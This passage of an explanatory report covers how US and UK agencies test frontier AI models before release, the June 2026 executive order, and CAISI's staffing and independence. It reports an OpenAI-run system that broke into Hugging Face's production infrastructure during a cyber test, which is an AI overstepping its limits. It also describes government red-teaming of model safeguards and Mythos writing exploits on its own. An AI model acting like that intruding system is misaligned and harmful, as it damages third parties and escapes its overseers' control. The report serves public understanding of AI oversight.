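# How governments review frontier AI models before release for risks to national security and the economy

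## What is an official review of an AI model, and what can it examine?

In an official review of an AI model, a government body examines what the model can do and how well its developer has protected it against misuse, usually before the public can use it. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) for this work in 2023, and the United States has a counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems more secure, neither of which requires the power to forbid anything. But what a review can and cannot establish has mattered much more since June 2026, when US officials asked the developer OpenAI to hold back one model and used export controls to make its rival Anthropic withdraw two others.

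The reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most capable models of their day. A general-purpose model can do varied tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions in chemistry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses much the same definition of a frontier model. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear. American policy has a separate category, the "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified threshold of skill in cyber operations. A model could therefore be at the frontier in mathematics or medicine and still not be a covered frontier model.

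### How a model reaches its users

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, refines it with further training, and then combines it with other software to make a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the system through which most people have used it. Both the model and the system have safeguards against misuse. Model-level safeguards come from training, which gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards are added around the model, such as filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Reviewers who have access only to the model cannot judge these filters. If they have access only to the finished system, they may conclude that the model is harmless when the filters are blocking its harmful outputs.

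The developer's own staff are the first to use a new model. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know least about this stage. Reviewers have the most influence at this point, because the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or shelve it. But they see an unfinished system, and better tools around the model can later bring out abilities that an early test missed. Outside researchers have reportedly brought out cyber skills this way in some models after release.

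Internal use of a model carries its own risks. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that in the summer of 2026, during a cyber capability test, a system running on OpenAI's models found a security hole and used it to enter the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. A review timed to a model's launch cannot prevent harm from earlier internal use. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

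Next, the developer may give early access to trusted partners, organisations that usually use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. Once partners have the model, reviewers can hear how it performs on working networks, and the developer can still tighten the filters, keep the group of partners small or postpone the launch. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation should be one.

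Paid access extends use of the model to customers, who send requests over the internet while the model stays on servers the developer controls. The developer can monitor these requests, close accounts and deploy a fix for every user at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A fine-tuned version may behave differently from the one the reviewer tested.

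After general release, anyone can sign up to use a model, and reviewers find out what their tests missed. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) warns of a gap between what systems show in testing and how reliably they perform in real conditions, which vary with how an organisation deploys them. Anthropic describes a small example involving a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, which it built to pick out dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. On artificial test conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On live traffic, it began to flag people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic could correct for this because it still held the model. A government can also act after release, as the Commerce Department did on 12 June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's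 Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them.

Open weights remove that possibility. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them can run, study and alter the model on their own machines. This greatly benefits researchers and small companies, and it lets more people look for faults. But the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix, and a skilled user can train the safeguards away. The last useful time to review an open-weight model is therefore before publication, and a sensible reviewer will assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues argue that such models need additional testing, beyond the methods that suit closed ones. They also estimated, on evidence up to late 2025, that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so whatever a reviewer finds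 in a closed model may soon appear in an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

### Tests, audits and licences

People use "review" for several different activities, and some of the argument about the American arrangements comes from running them together.

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries hard to get the most out of it, for example whether it can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software or correct a novice's mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Safeguards interfere with these tests because a refusal conceals whether the model could have answered. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tests don't measure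 how many people would want to misuse an ability or whether the released product would let them.

A safeguard test checks whether a determined user can get round a model's protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this kind of testing in unusual detail. The company supplied versions ranging from a wholly unprotected model to one with every safeguard in place, along with design documents and its classifiers' scores for each attempt. The government testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, and in one case restructured its safeguards because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The account is the company's own and favourable to it, but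 in it Anthropic acknowledges that expert attacks got through the defences. A test in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when testers have little time or access.

The decision to release often depends on both results. In 2025, several developers tested their new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, so the case for release depended on how well those safeguards worked.

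An audit here means a check of whether an organisation follows the relevant standards, policies or procedures, though some writers also use the word for tests of the model itself. The auditor reads records and interviews staff to establish, for example, whether a developer ran the tests that its own safety policy requires. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Whether a company passes depends on how well it follows its rules and keeps its records, not on what its model can do, so a company with a dangerous model can pass if its rules are lax.

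A licence is legal permission that a developer must have before releasing a model. An authority might grant or refuse one based on any test or audit, but a test result has no legal force by itself. The White House order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary oversight short of formal licensing.

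That assurance has a gap, because the clause does not extend to export controls, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center infers that Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI, though OpenAI's announcement mentions only a request. Whatever the motive, a developer who waits for official approval before launching is in much the same position as a licence applicant.

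### One skill, two uses

Much of the difficulty in judging a capability comes from dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve good or harmful ends. For example, a model that looks for flaws in software might find a place where a program mishandles its memory and construct an input that makes the program fail. Defenders and attackers can both use this work, defenders to write a patch and attackers to write code that takes over the machine.

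People were already using AI in both ways before 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw of this sort in a widely used database engine, and that one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. State-linked groups had used AI to analyse published vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. Models have grown much stronger since, and the cyber ability of Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, prompted the June order.

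A reviewer cannot tell from a high score on such a test whether release would do more good or harm. Making the model refuse everything to do with hacking is not a solution, since that would hamper the people who repair software. But a reviewer can influence who gets the ability first. The trusted-partner stage is meant to give hospitals, banks and utilities early access so that they have time to fix security holes before the same tool reaches everyone. The Congressional Research Service compares this approach to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a laser, can become available to millions of people on the day it launches.

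### Which risks come under review

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, and they caution that some risks belong to more than one. Misuse covers deliberate harm: fraud with fabricated voices and images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. Malfunction covers harm that nobody intended, from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks arise from the wide use of AI across society, such as the loss of jobs or the weakening of people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.)

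Official reviews mostly address misuse, and only misuse that bears on national security. The June order's benchmarking process is narrower still and measures only cyber capabilities. Reviewers give less attention to fraud and manipulation, which already do well-documented harm, than to weapons. Some testing programmes cover loss of control, but the Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in American policy from such concerns, which it calls AI safety, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

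Reviews barely cover systemic risks, because testing a single model can't measure them. A month of testing can show whether a model can break into a network, but no amount of testing will show how many firms will stop hiring junior staff, because that depends on prices, managers and rival models. Reviews do cover economic harm caused by misuse. An attack on a payment system or a power grid damages the economy as well as security, and the order lists community banks and local utilities among those it is meant to protect.

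### Why a government tests what the developer has tested

Developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and they know those models better than any official does. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) concluded that a handful of companies hold the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government is trying to catch up. The case for official testing therefore has to rest on something the companies lack.

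Classified knowledge is the clearest example. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, a tester must know whether it is correct, and much of the information needed to check it is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department with this knowledge, spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. It then wrote a list of warning signs, classified at a level that allowed Anthropic to see it, and the company used the list to build its nuclear classifier. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share its secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. An NNSA official told Axios (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024) that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such work, and it is hard to think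 of anyone else who could have done it.

Independence is a sound argument for government testing, because a developer under pressure to launch has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably and keep the details private, and a government tester does not. But when the review is voluntary, the tester depends on the developer for access. The tester may also be accountable to nobody else. FAS criticises the June order for letting one authority both set the standard and verify whether a model meets it, with no outside party to catch errors.

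Government testers can also compare models from different companies by putting them all through the same tests. Each company measures its own models with its own tasks and tools, so figures from two companies are seldom comparable. CAISI is well placed to make these comparisons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and NIST had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with agreements, which already included Anthropic and OpenAI. Any comparison still covers only the developers who agree to take part. The public also sees little of these comparisons, because the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

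## Who reviews models in the United States?

Several American agencies share the work of reviewing frontier models. CAISI does the civilian testing under voluntary agreements with developers, with help from specialists at other agencies. Officials close to the president decide what to do about the results. Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, so two administrations have been able to create it, rename it and change its instructions on their own authority.

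### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The civilian evaluator began with voluntary commitments under President Joe Biden, when leading developers agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department and to follow official testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). On 30 October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that required companies to give the government safety data on advanced systems. NIST founded the US AI Safety Institute the next month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST is a measurement laboratory, more than a century old, that writes standards and test methods. It isn't a regulator, and neither was the institute, which could test a model but had no power to order its developer to do anything.

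The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. It also describes a plan for the institute to work with its British counterpart on suggested safety improvements for both companies. The announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

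President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, which ended the duty to share safety data less than fifteen months after Biden imposed it. The voluntary agreements did not depend on the order, so they survived and are still the basis of American testing.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also told to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems and to defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad, tasks that have little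 to do with the safety of American models.

Accounts differ somewhat on how much changed in practice. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main role largely the same, since it would continue to evaluate models, negotiate voluntary agreements and coordinate with other agencies. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the announcement made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government, whereas the old institute's mission had included collaboration with academics and civil society. Oduro concedes, however, that the old institute often neglected bias and discrimination. The two accounts are compatible, since the centre kept its testing work but was no longer expected to listen to academics and civil society as well as industry. CAISI also became an advocate for the companies whose products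 it tests, and some members of Congress have since discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote growth.

Under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The administration thus kept pre-deployment evaluation and gave it a national security purpose, though it had dropped the word "safety".

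### The agreements of May 2026 and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. According to NIST, the agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and shared research. They also support testing in classified environments. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

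NIST says the agreements should lead to "voluntary product improvements" and help officials follow the international competition in AI. A company can therefore receive a list of weaknesses from CAISI and decide which to fix. Later that month, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre.

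CAISI is too small to employ experts on every weapon that a model might help someone build, so it borrows them from other parts of government. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which dates from November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from four departments. The Energy Department's members were ten national laboratories, and the Defense Department's included its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles cyber defence, represented Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health represented the health department.

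By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. They contribute specialists and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The taskforce also gives CAISI technical feedback. Nothing in NIST's description suggests that taskforce members vote on whether a model should be released.

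### What the other agencies contribute

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know better than most what a skilled state attacker can do and where a model would make a difference. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Commerce Department's instructions of June 2025 put CAISI in charge of "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. This implies that another agency, which could be the NSA, would lead the classified ones. Some members of Congress want to make the NSA the main reviewer. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of a bill that would do so, says that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

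CISA matters most after reviewers find a risk. It protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. If a test shows that a new model can break into a common type of industrial controller, CISA is the obvious agency to warn the utilities that use the controller before attackers reach them. But it is poorly equipped to do this. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA* reports that the agency has had no permanent director since January 2025 and that, by House Democrats' count, the administration has fired, sidelined or pushed out nearly 1,000 of its employees. In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead it.

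The Treasury is concerned with the financial system, which an AI-assisted attack could disrupt. So far, its visible role in reviews has been more political than technical. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions about Anthropic's Mythos, and he and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models. The Treasury was not a founding member of TRAINS.

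The National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created in 2021, is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity. The director has no laboratory and tests no models, but can gather what other agencies know and present it to the president. Sean Cairncross, who held the post until November 2026, took part in the Mythos discussions. He had also begun helping to run CAISI, after Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to co-manage the centre in about April 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays The Information's report of the invitation, which cites a senior Commerce official.

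These arrangements gave the testers only a limited role in the decisions of June 2026, when the government withdrew Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and officials briefed the centre's director, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Much of this comes from unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and an official record of the deliberations might differ. But the account is consistent with CAISI's formal role, since nobody in the government has to follow its advice.

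### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate this work. The name reflects an executive order of 29 September, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that the two terms mean the same thing for now, and that only Congress can change the definition in statute. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn.

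Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the Force. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members, as Carter reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group answers to Trump and Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where the civilian testers work.

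The White House published few details, so most of what is publicly known about the Force's duties comes from press accounts of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force will study risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, and will consult departments including Defense, Justice and Homeland Security. Its report to Trump is due after 120 days, in February 2027, and will cover subjects including standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force also told AI labs to report incidents. Compliance is presumably voluntary, since the charter reportedly lists a legal duty to notify the government as a question still to be examined.

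Coordination was missing in June, and a chairman with access to both the intelligence and the president could supply it. It is much less clear whether the Force will review models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority came with it, or whether it would include "reviewing the most advanced models", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Ferguson's place among the vice chairs weakens the objection about consumer protection, which is part of the Federal Trade Commission's job. Toh's objection to secrecy is harder to rebut while the charter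 is known only from leaks and the July testing framework remains secret.

### A small centre without a permanent head

CAISI's funding has not kept pace with its work. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's AISI receives, and that it has no permanent leader and has published no recent research. The allocation is the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the models have become far more capable and the number of companies with agreements has grown from two to five. Transformer gives a higher figure, about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. With the loan included, it puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, rather than about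 eight times. It also reports that AISI has more than three times the staff.

Few people in Washington defend the figure. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and said that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A bill that the committee approved would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. CAISI does have some excellent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led research at OpenAI on making models behave as their makers intend. But a small expert team can test only a limited number of models in the weeks before a launch, and its tests will probably be more superficial when several launches coincide.

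Three people have led CAISI since April 2026. That month the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed Burns four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman has been acting head since then. According to NIST (2026), Raman had just become director of NIST after serving as dean of engineering at Purdue University. Raman leads CAISI part-time, since the main job is running NIST, the much larger institute that contains it.

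Withholding the results may do more damage than either problem. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press gives no date for the stop, but says that members of Congress began asking about it in August. Neither account includes an official explanation. Secrecy is easy to justify for the details of a biological test or an unpatched security hole, but harder to justify for everything, because outside researchers then cannot check CAISI's methods, and the public cannot tell a model that passed from one that CAISI never tested. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards.

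The published record can also make CAISI look less useful than it is. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may be due to the difference in staff, or equally to what each agency allows companies to disclose. In 2025, Anthropic credited testers from both countries with finding weaknesses in its safeguards.

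### Closer to the White House

The latest change, according to two news reports, is closer White House supervision of CAISI's testers. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. On 12 October, The Information had cited a White House official as saying that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Neither report is based on a published order, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

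Critics see a loss of independence. They warn that political staff could alter or tone down findings, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, that would embarrass a favoured company or complicate the president's policy. Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS told the Associated Press that such institutions should rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The critics' worry has a particular basis because the administration has already removed one director within days and, according to Transformer, stopped the publication of reports.

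Others expect CAISI to gain influence, and perhaps money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Events in June 2026 support this view. CAISI was then formally part of a standards institute, some distance from the president. Its tests seem to have counted for little when officials decided what to do about Anthropic's models, so its independence seems to have been of little use.

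CAISI also had less independence to lose than the criticism implies. No statute protects it, and the White House could intervene in its affairs well before October. Having a separate office did put some distance between the people who measure a model and the people who want a particular answer. Closer contact could make CAISI's findings more influential inside the government but less visible outside it, so both predictions could come true. If CAISI resumed publishing, that would be the clearest sign that its testers can still report unwelcome results. A larger budget would be some evidence that the White House values them. Neither had happened when the Associated Press reported in November.

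The reporting line has since become more complicated. Cairncross lost the post of National Cyber Director in November, and on 23 November a White House official told MeriTalk that Clayton would fill it until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, the Pentagon official Kirsten Davies (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). If the October plan still holds, CAISI's senior staff now answer in part to Clayton, who also runs the intelligence agencies and chairs the Force.

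On 3 December members of the Force met six companies to discuss the safety pledges the companies had signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors and set up internal teams to monitor their models. CNA's account describes no role for CAISI in this. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked what role remains for government testing if the largest companies build their own evaluation systems and choose their own outside evaluators. The White House statement on the meeting repeated "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, the methods that keep data and payments secret. CNA's summary does not identify the agency that made the assessment.

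## What does the June 2026 executive order set up?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it had decided not to release to the public because the model was too good at breaking into software. The company gave it first to people who defend computer systems. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government procedure for this kind of early access.

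### The model behind the order

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the Mythos 5 that the government withdrew in June. According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's staff had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers. Every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

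Finding these flaws took little human effort. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses on its own. Another copy of the model assessed whether each reported flaw was real and worth pursuing. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

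An attacker must also write code that exploits the flaw, and earlier models were poor at that. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for a set of now-patched flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, give this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. They worried most that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

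This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders could check little of it in April. Anthropic withheld the details because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. It did publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some findings, which will let others confirm later that it had them at the time. Washington did not have to rely on Anthropic's word for long, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the model's abilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

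Defenders also got access first because of the unpatched flaws. A model can find a flaw overnight, but maintainers may need weeks to fix it and get the fix to users. Anthropic's 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million of free use. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier bug-finding tools did. But they think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers are careless about release.

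Anthropic was also discussing the model with US officials, although the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company around March by declaring it a "supply chain risk". By May, Axios reported, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway, and was considering an executive order. The Center for American Progress also traces the order to the Mythos announcement.

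### Section 3, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending computer networks, and it includes a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, which was to act through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, so the centre's only formal input was through NIST, its parent agency.

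The order first requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process, a set of tasks for measuring and comparing models' advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, reads the order to mean that the Director designates individual models.

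Cooley also infers from the word "maintained" that the process will change as frontier models advance, and contrasts its secrecy with the European Union's published criteria. Updating the threshold is sensible because a skill that only one model has in April may be common by autumn. But developers cannot tell from public information whether their next model will be covered. The order partly compensates by letting officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

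A developer can ask whether a model counts as covered while it is still being developed. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's intellectual property and guard against leaks and insider threats. The developer and the government can also choose together which trusted partners get early access. This gives the government a new role, since Anthropic had assembled its own group in April. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order does not provide for disagreements over who should get it.

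In the White House text, the 30-day period runs before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many accounts get this wrong. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, both say the period runs before a model's public release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes it correctly.

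The difference can add weeks to a launch. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 15 October. The government could have it from 2 August, 30 days before partners and 74 days before the public. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before everyone else, so the whole delay can exceed the 30 days (cut from 90 in a draft). The order also doesn't specify when the period would begin for a developer that planned no partner stage.

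Section 3 has no procedure for handling a bad result. It sets no standard that a model must meet and gives no one the power to extend the 30-day period. Officials who are still worried when that period ends can ask the developer to wait, or they can look for authority in another law.

Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The president gave up very little by including this clause. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, explains that a permit scheme would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without either, courts would have quickly blocked the scheme.

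The order's general provisions leave intact any authority that agencies already have by law, such as export controls. They also prevent anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not rely on it to object if a review ran past 30 days. Some commentators therefore never believed the scheme was voluntary. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, called it mandatory in practice as soon as the order appeared. The order's text does not make participation mandatory, and the case for that view depends on what officials did to Anthropic and OpenAI later in June.

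### What people at the briefings described

The agencies appear to have met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Some attendees still felt they had received little guidance on how it would work.

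Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people with knowledge of these meetings. According to the fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model is one whose weights stay with its developer. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

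The reported definition does not fully match the order, which makes cyber skill the only criterion and has the NSA set the threshold. The definition adds a condition about weights, and its mention of national security risks in general could cover biological weapons as well as hacking. Officials may use the NSA's benchmark to decide what counts as a risk, but they have not said so publicly.

During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of a new model for at least a month, which would address some of the risk that a review timed to launch misses. On the day of the meeting, Hugging Face published an analysis relevant to this risk, which attributed 17,600 hacking actions over five days in July to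 two OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased. But under such a restriction, a developer that uses its newest model to write code would lose a useful tool for a month, and because the framework is voluntary, it could avoid the loss by not submitting the model.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testers would then measure something very close to the final product, but they would find problems late, when retraining is expensive and partners are waiting. The order refers to models "under development" and would allow earlier testing.

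Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review, and no single office will be responsible for it. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios' sources.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

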